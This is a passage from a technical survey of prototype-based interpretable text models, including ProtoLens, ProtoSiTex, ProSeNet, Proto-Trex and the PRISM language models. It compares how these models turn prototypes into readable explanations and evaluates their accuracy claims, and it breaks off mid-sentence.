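ProtoLens ends with logistic regression on the similarities, so its score is a simple sum, unlike ProtoryNet's. In a published film review, the span "highly entertaining flick" has a similarity of 0.708 and a weight of 0.985, giving a product of 0.70. The products for spans about great actors and comedy are 0.68 and 0.14. The model rescales the similarities before multiplying, so these products show relative shares rather than exact amounts.

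Short spans can be misleading. In one explanation, "ended up watching it the whole 2 hours" counts against a film because it resembles sentences by viewers who forced themselves to stay to the end, but a fan could have written the same words. ProtoLens also extracts a span for every prototype, even if nothing in the text fits. In another review, it matches a prototype about visually stunning stories with "is a story of injustice, struggle", at a similarity of 0.319.

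To keep the prototypes meaningful, training repeatedly moves each one towards real sentences. It clusters the training sentences and keeps the 50 nearest to each cluster centre as candidates. It then averages the three candidates most similar to the prototype and moves the prototype towards that average, by a fixed step if the prototype is far away and almost exactly onto the average if it is close. Removing this alignment lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Removing the diversity term lowered it by 1.4 to 3.1 points on four datasets and by 1.1 on the fifth. However, the formula printed for this term would pull prototypes together instead of spreading them out.

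ProtoLens reached 90.3% on IMDb, 93.7% on Amazon, 96.2% on Yelp, 96.3% on hotel reviews and 93.1% on Steam. The preprint reports a lead over ProtoryNet on all five datasets, but it compares ProtoLens with the version of ProtoryNet that has a frozen encoder. The tuned version did better than ProtoLens on IMDb and equally well on Yelp, while ProtoLens led by 1.9 points on Amazon and by less than one point on hotel reviews and Steam. ProtoLens's lead over black-box models also depends on the baseline. The preprint's only transformer baseline, MPNet, scored 84.6% on IMDb, but the DistilBERT of Hong and colleagues outperformed ProtoLens on all five datasets.

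The Amazon figures need some caution, because all ten prototypes printed for that dataset read like restaurant reviews. Either the preprint shows the wrong prototypes or the data were not general product reviews. The explanations printed for IMDb are also simpler than the best model's. They come from a model with 10 prototypes, which reaches 88.4%, while the best model uses 40 and reaches 90.3%.

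### ProtoSiTex and reviews with several labels

The models described so far assign one label to each text. A hotel review may need several, such as "Food" and "Room & Amenities". Nareti and colleagues designed ProtoSiTex for this case. It splits sentences at commas and semicolons and assigns each part to its nearest prototype.

In the clustering phase, one set of loss terms pulls parts and prototypes together, and another spreads the prototypes out and favours clear assignments. In the best setting, the first set had a weight of 0.01 and the second 0.98. The remaining 0.01 went to the classification loss, so the labels have some influence, although Nareti and colleagues call this phase unsupervised.

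The classification phase ties prototypes to labels. If the parts assigned to a prototype carry the label "Food", that label becomes a target for the prototype. A network then predicts a score $g_{kc}$ for prototype $k$ and label $c$. With $k(j)$ as the prototype nearest to part $j$ and $S_i$ as the parts of sentence $i$, the document's score is

$$\hat y_c = \min\Big(1,\; \sum_i \min\big(1, \sum_{j\in S_i} g_{k(j)c}\big)\Big)$$

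This adds up weak evidence, unlike the logical "or" that Nareti and colleagues say it approximates. In a review of nine sentences, about the average length in their data, a score of 0.12 per sentence is enough for the total to reach 1. The scores $g_{kc}$ also depend on the document, because attention mixes its content into them, so the same prototype can favour different labels in different reviews.

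The hotel data consist of 3,002 Tripadvisor reviews of 275 hotels, with eight possible labels. Ten trained annotators labeled each review and marked the phrases responsible for the labels. Their agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85 (1 would be perfect).

ProtoSiTex has an average F1 score of 87.2 on these reviews, and ProtoryNet has 62.6. This gap is little evidence of whether it is better to compare sentences or smaller parts. ProtoryNet's balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for present and absent labels, is exactly 50%, as it would be for a model that gives every review the same labels. ProSeNet and ProtoLens also score 50%, and their results are identical on all three measures. These models, as the researchers ran them, evidently failed to learn the task. The comparison on single-label data is fairer. ProtoSiTex reached 96.6% on IMDb and 84.2% on tweets,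 against 88.2% and 72.9% for ProtoryNet, though it used a stronger encoder.

Plain encoders are a harder test. The table shows each encoder's score alone and then as part of ProtoSiTex.

| Encoder | Hotel reviews, F1 | IMDb, accuracy | Tweets, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 87.2 → 87.2 | 96.3 → 96.6 | 83.2 → 84.2 |
| ELECTRA | 86.8 → 84.5 | 95.1 → 95.1 | 81.1 → 81.3 |
| XLNet | 87.0 → 83.9 | 94.7 → 94.9 | 77.2 → 78.0 |
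| Nomic Embed v2 | 83.1 → 81.3 | 93.7 → 93.7 | 81.9 → 83.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.3 → 76.8 | 96.3 → 96.5 | 78.7 → 79.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.1 → 78.5 | 96.7 → 96.9 | 82.7 → 83.8 |

ProtoSiTex scores slightly higher than the encoders on tweets and about the same on film reviews. On hotel reviews, the multi-label task it was designed for, it does no better than RoBERTa-large and loses 1.7 to 5.6 points with the other five encoders.

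Where a model splits text can affect which labels it predicts. In one published error, the phrase "Spacious room with balcony with amazing view of the valley and the falls" should have two labels, one for the room and one for the location. Because the phrase contains no comma, the model treats it as one part, assigns it to one prototype and predicts only the room label.

### ProtoSemImage and prototypes with an order

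ProtoryNet and ProtoSiTex use prototypes that each stand for a single sentence or part of one. *ProtoSemImage* (Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki, 2026) also works with small units of text, but its prototypes are as large as a document. It turns every word into a pixel with four channels, two for topic, one for sentiment and one for emphasis. Each sentence becomes a row of pixels, and an extra row between two sentences records how topic and sentiment change. A class has two prototypes, each an image with room for eight sentences.

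A convolutional encoder produces one vector per sentence, and a differentiable form of dynamic time warping aligns the document's sentence vectors with those of each prototype. The distance to a class is the distance to its nearest prototype, and a softmax over the negative distances gives the class probabilities. The explanation shows the aligned sentences and marks where their topic or sentiment differs.

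Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki compared this with a model that has the same encoder, word colours and training schedule but represents each class by a vector. On Amazon reviews with ten classes (five product categories, each positive or negative), the image prototypes averaged 35.4% over three random seeds and the vector prototypes 27.8%. The image prototypes scored higher with every seed, by 4.3 to 11.8 points. Three seeds are a small sample, but this is the best-controlled test among these four models of how the prototype's form affects performance.

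Both versions have low absolute accuracy. The table gives single runs, and on Amazon the image prototypes did better in that run than in their three-seed average. The third row uses the same four channels but replaces the prototypes with an ordinary softmax classifier.

| Model | Amazon, 10 classes | 20 Newsgroups | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image prototypes | 41.5% | 17.8% | 69.8% |
| Vector prototypes | 39.1% | 17.0% | 68.9% |
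| Same channels, softmax | 62.1% | 44.5% | 85.1% |
| Convolutional network on full word embeddings | 61.8% | 54.8% | 84.0% |

On Amazon and IMDb, the softmax version matches the convolutional network, so the reduction to four channels does not hurt performance there. The loss of about 20 points on Amazon comes from the comparison with prototypes, which is supposed to explain the decision. On 20 Newsgroups, the reduction to four channels lowers the score by another ten points. All models were trained on only 10,000 documents for six epochs, so longer training might narrow the gaps.

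To test whether the model uses word order, the researchers joined texts on two topics and labeled each document with the topic of the first text. Each document had a counterpart with the two halves swapped and the other label. Image prototypes reached 83.7% accuracy, vector prototypes 74.4% and a recurrent network with attention 91.6%. Shuffling the sentences lowered the accuracy of the image prototypes to 40.7%. On the ordinary Amazon reviews, shuffling changed accuracy by only 0.3 points, so order mattered little there.

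Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki put the limit for a model that ignores order at 20%, but a model that recognised both topics could guess between them and be right half the time. Vector prototypes also exceed 50%, so they must use order too. They may get it from the rows between sentences, which record the direction of a change in topic and are present in both the vector and image versions. A model therefore doesn't need image prototypes to use order, although they were more accurate in this single run.

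Adding prototypes lowered accuracy on the Amazon reviews from 41.5% with two per class to 22.0% with four and 15.2% with eight, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. According to Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki, this happens because every document is then close enough to some prototype, and nothing keeps the prototypes of one class apart. A term that separates them raised accuracy with four prototypes to 37.9%. The smaller effects in their ablations are uncertain because accuracy had a standard deviation of almost six points across seeds. For instance, one prototype per class gave 34.6%, which is 6.9 points below the run with two but less than one point below the three-seed average.

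## How a prototype vector is turned into readable text

Prototype models for text compute with vectors, which must be turned into text for people to read. The methods for doing this differ most in whether the model also computes with the displayed text. Suppose an explanation shows a similarity of 0.8 between an input and a stored review. If the prototype is exactly the embedding of that review, 0.8 is the similarity between the input and the review. But if the review is only the training text nearest to the prototype, 0.8 is the similarity between the input and the prototype, and the review itself may be much less similar to the input.

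| Method | Example | Does the model compute with the displayed text? |
|---|---|---|
| Projection onto a whole text | ProSeNet, sentence-level Proto-Trex | Yes, if neither prototype nor encoder changes afterwards |
| Projection onto a shortened text | ProSeNet | Only with the words that remain |
| Nearest training text, for display only | proto-lm, word-level Proto-Trex | No |
| List of nearest training texts | ProtoTEx | No |
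| Text from a decoder | Tried for ProtoTEx, then dropped | No |
| Label from a language model | *Prototype Language Models* | No |

### Projection onto whole texts

To save computation, Ming and Qu project ProSeNet's prototypes onto training sequences only every four epochs (passes through the training data). Between projections, gradient descent moves the prototypes away from the training embeddings. It also changes the encoder, so a review's embedding would change even if the prototype did not. The displayed review's embedding therefore matches the prototype exactly only if projection is the last step of training. The runs on fault logs, heartbeats and proteins lasted 24, 36 and 40 epochs, all multiples of four, so they may have ended with a projection.

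In the sentence-level version of Proto-Trex, Friedrich and colleagues project the prototypes and then retune only the last linear layer. The encoder and prototypes stay fixed during retuning, so each prototype still equals the embedding of its displayed text while the weights adapt to the prototypes' new positions. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent, first without projection and then with projection and retuning.

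| Encoder | Yelp | Film reviews | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 94.1 → 93.6 | 83.2 → 80.1 | 83.1 → 73.2 |
| CLIP, text part | 93.4 → 87.2 | 73.6 → 63.5 | 80.7 → 67.8 |

CLIP lost 6 to 13 points even though the last layer could adapt, so many of its ten prototypes had probably ended up far from any training text. ProSeNet lost almost nothing on Yelp compared with ordinary recurrent networks. It started with at least 100 prototypes, and its encoder could adjust after each projection, unlike Proto-Trex's frozen encoders.

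### Shortening a prototype

A whole review often contains words that have little to do with its role as a prototype. ProSeNet can therefore project onto part of a sequence, dropping some words or events and keeping the rest in order:

$$s_i = \underset{s \in \mathrm{sub}(X)}{\arg\min}\; \|r(s) - \mathbf{p}_i\|_2, \qquad \mathbf{p}_i \leftarrow r(s_i)$$

Here $r$ is the encoder and $\mathrm{sub}(X)$ contains every subsequence of every training sequence. The prototype becomes the embedding of the shortened text, so the model uses only the remaining words.

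A text of $T$ words has $2^T$ subsequences, because each word can stay or go. A 20-word review has about a million. For 64,000 such reviews, roughly the size of the Yelp training set, the total is 67 billion. A protein of 275 amino acids alone has about $6 \times 10^{82}$. Ming and Qu therefore use beam search, which follows up only the best few candidates in each round. With a beam width of 3, it works as follows:

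1. Find the three training sequences whose embeddings are closest to the prototype.
2. Remove one word from one of the three, in every possible way, and embed each result.
3. Keep the three results closest to the prototype and repeat step 2 with them.
4. Return the closest subsequence.

For three 20-word reviews, the first round tests 60 shortened versions and the whole search tests at most 627. With beam width $w$ and $N$ training sequences, the amount of computation grows with $wT^2N$ instead of $2^TN$. But the search can miss a good result that requires removing two words together. If a review contains "not bad", removing "not" reverses the meaning and removing "bad" leaves a stray "not". Both versions may rank below the best three and be discarded before the search can remove the whole phrase.

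Shortening reduced the average prototype from 20.1 to 15.1 words on Yelp and from 274.5 to 130.7 amino acids on the protein data, without significantly changing accuracy on either. The printed formula has no term that favours short results, so shortening should remove a word only if doing so moves the embedding closer to the prototype. However, the paper defines a symbol for subsequence length that does not appear in the formula, so the program may penalise length directly.

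Some shortened reviews are still readable and others are not. The second column below contains the remaining words of four published prototypes.

| Gist of the full review | Words that remain |
|---|---|
| Excellent food, nice decor, a little pricey, amazing salmon | "excellent food nice was amazing" |
| Good pizza, but extremely slow delivery | "pizza is good but won't slow not" |
| One of the best in Toronto, great raspberry flavour, exceptional pistachio | "of the best I had was was" |
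| Fabulous place, outstanding food, delightful owner, recommended | "the was and was highly recommend" |

The first result is readable and also useful, because it suggests that the remark about the price does not matter. In the last two, the search dropped "exceptional", "outstanding" and "delightful" but kept "was" twice. The search only requires the embedding of the remaining words to lie near the prototype, and with a recurrent encoder those words need not form a meaningful phrase. Ming and Qu prefer projection over a decoder partly because it ties every prototype to a sequence that occurred in the data. Shortening weakens this advantage because it can produce text that no customer wrote, such as "the was and was highly recommend".

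ProSeNet's display prints the whole review with the six remaining words in capitals. This makes the review readable again, but a reader will probably take "outstanding" as a reason for the match, although the model uses an embedding of only those six words, which do not include it. The display suits proteins better, because biologists do not read them as sentences. The published example shows related proteins next to the prototype, so biologists can check whether the highlighted residues also occur in them.

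Friedrich and colleagues use a simpler method to shorten the prototypes of whole sentences. They cut off everything after two sentences or 15 tokens, and limit the change in meaning by requiring a minimum cosine similarity, initially 0.8, between the short and full versions. The results are easy to read because the remaining words are consecutive. But the cut can remove a reviewer's verdict, which often comes at the end. One shortened prototype stops at "didn't get our entree for" and omits the final sentence, which says that the service was terrible.

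### The nearest text, for display only

Xie and colleagues also call their method projection, but their equation changes only the text attached to a prototype, not its vector. The search covers only training texts of the prototype's own class, so it can't return a closer text from another class. Word-level Proto-Trex also leaves its vectors unchanged, because its developers found projection unsuitable for embeddings that depend so heavily on context.

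Display-only matching avoids the loss of accuracy that projection can cause. *Learning to Explain* also uses this method. Letting its prototypes move away from their initial cluster centres during training raised average agreement with the imitated language models by 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points, and projecting them onto sentences could undo some of this gain. ProtoLens, from *Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification through Prototype Learning*, aligns its prototypes with representative data samples during training, which should keep them closer to real text.

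An example with invented two-dimensional embeddings shows what can go wrong. Three restaurant complaints lie at (2, 3.5), (0, 1.5) and (4, 1), and training has placed a prototype at their mean, (2, 2). The display shows the nearest complaint, which is at (2, 3.5), a squared distance of 2.25 from the prototype. A new review lies at (2, 1.5). The model uses ProSeNet's similarity, $\exp(-d^2)$, and the only prototype that contributes is this one, with a weight of 3 for "negative".

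| | Prototype at (2, 2) | Displayed complaint at (2, 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance from the new review | 0.25 | 4 |
| Similarity | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Contribution to "negative" | 2.34 | 0.05 |
| Probability of "negative" | 0.91 | 0.51 |

The model labels the new review negative with a probability of 0.91, and the explanation presents the displayed complaint as the reason, but the similarity between the two texts is only 0.02. If the model used the complaint's embedding as the prototype, as it would after projection, it would be almost undecided about the review. The model also gives the complaint itself a probability of only 0.58 of being negative, because its similarity to the prototype is only 0.11. The explanation would mislead a reader into expecting the complaint to be a clear negative.

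The distance between prototype and text limits how large such errors can be. For an input $\mathbf{e}$, a prototype $\mathbf{p}$ and a displayed text with embedding $\mathbf{t}$, the triangle inequality gives

$$\big|\, \|\mathbf{e}-\mathbf{p}\| - \|\mathbf{e}-\mathbf{t}\| \,\big| \;\le\; \|\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{t}\|$$

In the example, the new review is 0.5 from the prototype and 2 from the complaint. The difference of 1.5 equals the distance between the prototype and the complaint, which is the largest it can be. Printing the similarity between each text and the prototype it stands for could alert readers to such gaps. After projection, that similarity would always be 1.

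Xie and colleagues measured the average normalised distance between prototypes and their displayed texts on two datasets. With their loss, the distance was much smaller than with ProtoPNet's training loss and about the same as with ProtoTEx's training procedure. This suggests that their loss keeps the gap fairly small on average, but a few prototypes could still be far from their texts. The measurement also does not show how predictions would change if the model used the texts instead.

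With display-only matching, as in proto-lm, two different prototype vectors can also have the same nearest text. The same review can then appear twice in one explanation with different similarities, and the reader cannot see how the prototypes differ. After projection, two prototypes with the same text are the same vector, so they have equal similarities and act as one prototype with their weights added together.

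ProtoTEx has no projection either, but Das and colleagues rank the training examples by their distance from each prototype. The resulting list gives a better idea of where the vector lies than a single text does. A reader who saw all three restaurant complaints could look for what they have in common, which is closer to what their mean represents. But in their user studies, Das and colleagues showed only one sentence per prototype. They also rank the prototypes by distance from the input and treat the closest as the most influential, which is right only if the weights do not reverse the order.

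### Why decoders do badly on text

A decoder generates a new text from the prototype vector instead of retrieving an existing one. Decoding worked for the digit model of Li and colleagues, but a learned prototype for text often lies between the vectors of real texts, where decoding is difficult.

*Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (2015) decoded points on a straight line between the embeddings of two sentences. With a plain sequence autoencoder, the text switched abruptly from one sentence to the other, and the sentences in between were ungrammatical. A variational autoencoder, which is trained to spread each sentence over a region of the space instead of a single point, made the space smoother. But its reconstructions resembled the original sentences less as the sentences got longer. A prototype that stands for a long review would be especially hard to turn back into accurate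 text.

Part of the problem is how autoencoders learn. In *Educating Text Autoencoders*, Shen, Mueller and colleagues (2019) showed that a sufficiently powerful autoencoder can reproduce sentences from almost any arrangement of vectors, so similar sentences need not have nearby vectors. Their remedy is to corrupt the sentences and train the autoencoder to restore the originals, which makes it more likely to place similar texts close together.

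Smoothness can also fail in particular places. *On the Latent Holes of VAEs for Text Generation* (2021) found holes throughout the latent spaces of variational autoencoders, where vectors decoded into sentences unrelated in meaning to those decoded from neighbouring vectors. If a prototype lay in such a hole, its decoded text could be about something quite different from the nearby training texts.

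All three studies used decoders much weaker than today's language models. A stronger decoder would probably write more fluent text, but this could make errors harder to notice. One can check the decoded text by encoding it again and measuring its distance from the prototype, just as for a nearest training text. Even if the distance is small, the text is not a record of a real earlier case, so a user could not look up what happened to the patient or customer it describes.

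### Labels instead of texts

A short label is easier to read than a list of reviews. *Learning to Explain* illustrates its method with a hotel review that matches prototypes labelled "Cleanliness", "Service" and "Breakfast". The sentence about breakfast complains that the buffet had only a few cold pastries but praises the coffee. Its similarity to the "Breakfast" prototype is 0.75, and that prototype's weight for the positive class is 0.60, so the sentence adds 0.45 to the positive score. The label names only the topic, so a reader cannot tell whether the prototype represents good breakfasts or any mention of breakfast in a mostly positive set of reviews.

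A language model can write such labels automatically. In *Prototype Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4 names and describes each prototype, mainly from the tokens that the prototype makes more likely and from summaries of contexts in which it is highly active. The paper presents the results only as summaries of surface behaviour. The prototype language model has no projection step, because each position in a training text has only one observed next token, while a prototype should represent a distribution of possible next tokens. A label can describe the contexts in which a prototype is active better than any single text can, but it depends on which contexts the labelling model receives and how it interprets them.

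### One text, several possible reasons

The published displays give readers different amounts of help.

| Model | Cases shown | Numbers or labels | Marked words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProSeNet | Two or three in the examples | Similarity and class weight | Words that remain after shortening |
| Proto-Trex, sentence level | Four | Similarity, weight and their product | None |
| Proto-Trex, word level | Three | Similarity, weight and their product | Matching groups of words |
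| ProtoTEx, user study | Five | Prediction, in one condition | None |
| proto-lm, questionnaire | Five | Class of each case | None |

Similarity scores and weights show how much a prototype counts, but not why it matches. In an example from Friedrich and colleagues, a customer likes "the good food and kind service". The most important prototype is a review that calls a place a hidden gem with great friends and great times. Its similarity of 0.52 is multiplied by a weight of 8.07, which gives a contribution of 4.20. Another prototype praises both food and service and has a similarity of 0.90, but it contributes only 1.10. A reader can't tell from these numbers whether the first prototype matches because of its enthusiasm, its exclamation marks or something else.

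An example from ProtoTEx is more ambiguous. The input describes a "feeding frenzy" of internet sleuths looking for further misconduct by the politician Al Franken, and the model correctly labels it propaganda. One of the displayed sentences calls an investigation a witch hunt, another casts doubt on the FBI, and a third mentions a "Muslim spy ring". All three use loaded or suspicious language, but they are also all about scandals and investigations in American politics. The model may have learned to recognise propaganda, or only that this subject often goes with propaganda in the training data. Das and colleagues highlight the propaganda phrases, which makes the first explanation look obvious, but they point out that the model did not produce these highlights.

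Even highlights that come from the model may not explain why an input matches a prototype. Proto-lm can shade words by their attention weights, but it computes these weights for each text separately, before comparing the text with any prototype. The weights show which words contribute most to a text's embedding, not which words make two embeddings similar. If "food" is shaded dark in both the input and the displayed review, the similarity may still come from the words around it. Word-level Proto-Trex narrows the evidence to a few words, but their embeddings also contain information from the rest of the sentence.

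More examples can help separate the possible reasons. If the sentences nearest to a ProtoTEx prototype covered sport, medicine and politics but all exaggerated, the subject would be an unlikely explanation. A user could also rewrite the Franken sentence in neutral words, keeping the subject, and measure its similarity to the same prototype again. A large drop would suggest that the wording matters, while little change would point to the subject.

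## Prototypes in generative language models

A classifier chooses among a few classes, but a generative language model repeatedly chooses the next token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. *Prototype Language Models* introduces PRISM, a family of language models that explain these choices with prototypes. This PRISM is unrelated to the health-record model of the same name.

ProSeNet's linear layer has one weight for each pair of class and prototype, and in text generation every token in the vocabulary is a class. One of the largest PRISM models has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and 16,384 prototypes, so a layer like ProSeNet's would need about 820 million weights, in addition to the 1.56 billion parameters in the rest of the model. The model would also have to use the whole layer for every token it generates.

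PRISM avoids the table by reusing the language model's output matrix $W$. At each position, the transformer computes a vector called the hidden state, and $W$ converts it into one logit for each token in the vocabulary. PRISM's prototypes have the same length as the hidden state, so $W$ can convert each of them into logits too. The prototypes then add only 26 million parameters, or 1.7%, and training runs at 97% of its usual speed.

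### Splitting the hidden state

PRISM compares the hidden state $\mathbf{z}$ with every prototype by cosine similarity, sets negative values to zero and keeps only the $k$ highest:

$$a_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\mathbf{z}^\top\mathbf{p}_i}{\|\mathbf{z}\|\,\|\mathbf{p}_i\|}\right) \;\text{ for the top } k, \qquad a_i = 0 \;\text{ otherwise}$$

The active prototypes, weighted by these values, form an approximation of the hidden state. The difference between the two is the residual $\mathbf{r}$:

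$$\hat{\mathbf{z}} = \sum_i a_i\,\mathbf{p}_i, \qquad \mathbf{r} = \mathbf{z} - \hat{\mathbf{z}}$$

Because $W$ is linear, the logits split in the same way:

$$W\mathbf{z} = \sum_i a_i\,W\mathbf{p}_i + W\mathbf{r}$$

Suppose the hidden state is (3, 4) and there are two prototypes, (4, 0) and (0, 3), whose similarities to it are 0.6 and 0.8. The output weights for the token "help" are (1, 0.5). The table shows how much each prototype contributes to the token's logit when the model keeps both prototypes and when it keeps only the more similar one.

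| Contribution to "help" | $k=2$ | $k=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype (4, 0) | 2.4 | 0 |
| Prototype (0, 3) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Residual | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| Logit | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The logit is the same both times because the residual supplies whatever the prototypes miss. It would still be 5 with random prototypes, so an exact sum is no evidence that the prototypes explain anything. In ProSeNet, by contrast, the logit consists only of the prototypes' contributions. How well PRISM's prototypes explain the logit depends on whether training makes the residual small and the prototypes meaningful.

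One published example comes from a small model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The prompt is "Timmy learned that even if something breaks, it can be fixed with a little", and 16 prototypes are active. One of them mainly supports "bit", as in "a little bit". Another supports "help", "work" and "fix", and a third supports "love", "care" and "effort". A prototype's logits can also be negative, so an active prototype can make some tokens less likely, which ProSeNet's weights do not allow. The display combines 12 of the active prototypes and the residual in a single column, so a reader cannot see how much of a word's logit comes from the residual.

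### Four losses

PRISM learns the transformer and the prototypes together by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE} + \lambda_{rec}\,L_{rec} + \lambda_1 R_1 + \lambda_2 R_2$$

The cross-entropy $\mathrm{CE}$ penalises a low probability for the actual next token. The reconstruction loss $L_{rec}$ is the average squared length of the residual. The other two terms are clustering losses. With $a_{ti}$ as the activation of prototype $i$ at position $t$, $K$ prototypes and $n$ positions in the batch, they are

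$$R_1 = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_i \max_t a_{ti}, \qquad R_2 = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \max_i a_{ti}$$

$R_1$ pulls each prototype towards its most similar hidden state, as ProSeNet's evidence term does, and $R_2$ pulls each hidden state towards its most similar prototype. Both use the activations after the top-$k$ selection, so neither can move a prototype that is inactive throughout a batch.

The clustering losses distinguish these prototypes from the features in a sparse dictionary. Researchers usually obtain such features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a trained model's hidden states from a few directions at a time. The formula is the same as PRISM's, but a direction only has to be useful for rebuilding and need not resemble any hidden state that occurs in real text. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, add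 that a feature may rebuild a hidden state without being a causal unit in the model's computation. Without the clustering losses, PRISM amounts to a sparse dictionary. On TinyStories, the average prototype's highest similarity to any hidden state was only 0.18 without these losses and 0.99 with them, while the cross-entropy hardly changed (1.244 and 1.251). In a sentence about a birthday cake, the prototype that contributed most favoured "tiger", "gorilla" and "child" without clustering, and "cake", "pastry" and "batter" with it. Because PRISM has no projection, each prototype is still the centre of a group of similar contexts rather than one stored case.

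### The residual's share

The researchers measured how the residual's share of the prediction on TinyStories depends on the number of active prototypes, and the table shows the results. The third column gives the factor by which perplexity rises when the residual is removed. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy, and lower is better. The last column gives the correct token's average position in the active prototypes' own rankings, so a low number means that the prototypes point specifically to that token.

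| Active prototypes | Residual's share | Perplexity without the residual | Average position of the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16.0% | × 2.6 | 5.3 |
| 16 | 14.7% | × 1.9 | 15.4 |
| 32 | 13.0% | × 1.4 | 44.3 |
| 64 | 11.8% | × 1.2 | 43.1 |

Shorter explanations are more specific but leave more of the prediction to the residual. The residual's importance also depends on how it is measured. With 16 active prototypes, the prototypes supply 94% of the positive support for the correct token and the residual supplies 6%, yet removing the residual nearly doubles perplexity. Removing the prototypes harms performance far more, so the prediction clearly depends mostly on them.

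For the models trained on web text, the results table gives a reconstruction error of 0.06 to 0.09 instead of a share. This error is defined as a squared distance, so its meaning depends on the length of the hidden states. It cannot be read as 6% to 9% of the prediction. The three smaller web models also keep 256 prototypes active per token, too many for anyone to read.

Adding the prototype layer to an already trained language model works less well. With most or all of the transformer frozen, the prototypes supplied only 60% to 72% of the support for the correct token, and their best similarity to real hidden states averaged at most 0.47. Getting PRISM's explanations therefore requires training a model with the prototype layer from the start.

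### Accuracy compared with ordinary language models

The models have between 124 million and 1.6 billion parameters. The table compares them with ordinary GPT-style models of the same size after training both on 10 billion tokens. The benchmark score is the average accuracy on seven question-answering and reasoning tests. FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron are mainly web text.

| Training text | Parameters | Perplexity, GPT | Perplexity, PRISM | Benchmarks, GPT | Benchmarks, PRISM |
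|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 124M | 21.45 | 23.56 | 44.2% | 42.9% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 350M | 17.83 | 20.22 | 46.2% | 44.9% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 760M | 16.18 | 18.38 | 47.4% | 45.2% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.6B | 15.24 | 15.96 | 48.9% | 49.0% |
| Nemotron | 1.6B | 15.50 | 17.90 | 49.7% | 47.3% |

PRISM's benchmark average is never more than 2.5 points lower, but its perplexity is 5% to 15% higher in every comparison. The benchmarks understate the difference because some are too hard for models of this size. On WinoGrande, where guessing would score 50%, all the models score between 50% and 54%. On HellaSwag, where they do better than chance, PRISM trails by 4.8 points on the Nemotron data.

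The 1.6-billion-parameter PRISM model comes close to the ordinary model on FineWeb-Edu, but this doesn't show that the gap shrinks with size. That PRISM model came from a later run with twice as many prototypes and only 32 of them active, and the model of the same size on Nemotron has the largest gap of all. PRISM was also trained on up to 50 billion tokens, but no ordinary model was trained for as long for comparison. With 50 billion Nemotron tokens, PRISM reached 49.8% on the benchmarks, about the same as the ordinary model with 10 billion.

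Three of the paper's four authors are affiliated with Guide Labs, which develops interpretable language models and so has an interest in showing that interpretability has only small drawbacks. Two of the three also co-wrote the paper by Madsen and colleagues that presents the company's larger model, Steerling-8B. That model also splits its logits exactly, but into contributions from concepts instead of prototypes, and many of the concepts have human-readable names. Its benchmark average is within about 10% of those of comparable open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

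### Tracing an output to training data

If a model makes a false claim, its developers may want to know which training texts made the claim more likely. A standard estimate is the influence function,

$$I = \mathbf{g}_{query}^\top\, H^{-1}\, \mathbf{g}_{train}$$

where the two vectors are the gradients of the loss on the output in question and on a training example. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss, with a row and a column for every parameter. It is far too large to invert for a whole language model, so researchers use approximations such as EK-FAC. PRISM instead calculates the influence only for the prototypes, which simplifies the formula in two ways.

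First, much of $H$ is zero or small. For the reconstruction loss, the second derivatives that link prototypes $i$ and $j$ are proportional to

$$G_{ij} = \sum_t a_{ti}\,a_{tj}$$

so two prototypes that are never active together do not interact. The clustering losses add second derivatives only within each prototype, and training with them also makes the links between prototypes relatively weaker. A rough version of the score can therefore treat every prototype separately. This analysis covers the reconstruction and clustering losses but not the cross-entropy.

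Second, a training token affects only the prototypes that are active at its position. The researchers can store a short record for each token once and later score the whole training set without rerunning the model.

On a TinyStories model with 124 million parameters, this was 470 times as fast per query as EK-FAC. Nearly all of the speedup comes from the stored records, because PRISM was only about twice as fast without them. The quick version kept roughly 80% of the training sequences that the full prototype calculation ranked in the top 5%. The rankings also overlapped substantially with those of EK-FAC, although EK-FAC is an approximation too. A direct test would be to retrain the model without the top-ranked texts and check whether its output changes, but the paper leaves this to future work. The calculation also ignores how a training text changed the transformer, which determines which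 prototypes become active.

### Controllers and suppression

The researchers also tested whether they could change the model's answers by adjusting the prototypes' contributions. For multiple-choice tests, they froze a model with 1.6 billion parameters and trained a small linear controller for each test. The controller adds a correction to each answer's score based on the active prototypes. For comparison, they trained the same kind of controller on a sparse autoencoder's features.

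| Test | PRISM | With prototype controller | With autoencoder controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 41.9% | 43.2% | 43.4% |
| OpenBookQA | 35.2% | 37.2% | 34.2% |
| ARC Challenge | 30.4% | 31.5% | 29.4% |
| ARC Easy | 54.9% | 61.3% | 56.6% |
| Average | 40.6% | 43.3% | 40.9% |

ARC Easy accounts for more than half of the average gain of 2.7 points. The average omits tests with two possible answers, on which neither controller helped consistently. The autoencoder trained on only 10 million tokens, while the prototypes trained with the model on 10 billion, so the comparison favours the prototypes.

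In one published correction, the question asks what an incandescent bulb produces more of than an LED bulb. The controller weakens a prototype for colours, strengthens prototypes for electricity and heat, and changes the answer from "white light" to "heat". The paper supports this change with training texts explaining that incandescent bulbs turn most of their electricity into heat. Another question asks what some animals adjust to with a liquid from their skin. The controller strengthens one of the same prototypes and changes "humidity" to "heat". The controller may have learned that "heat" is often the right answer on this test. The training texts cannot show whether it did, because the researchers looked them up afterwards and the controller never used them.

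Suppression works while the model is generating text. To reduce sexual content, the researchers searched for prototypes whose most favoured tokens matched a list of keywords and found 86, or 0.5% of the total. At each step they added

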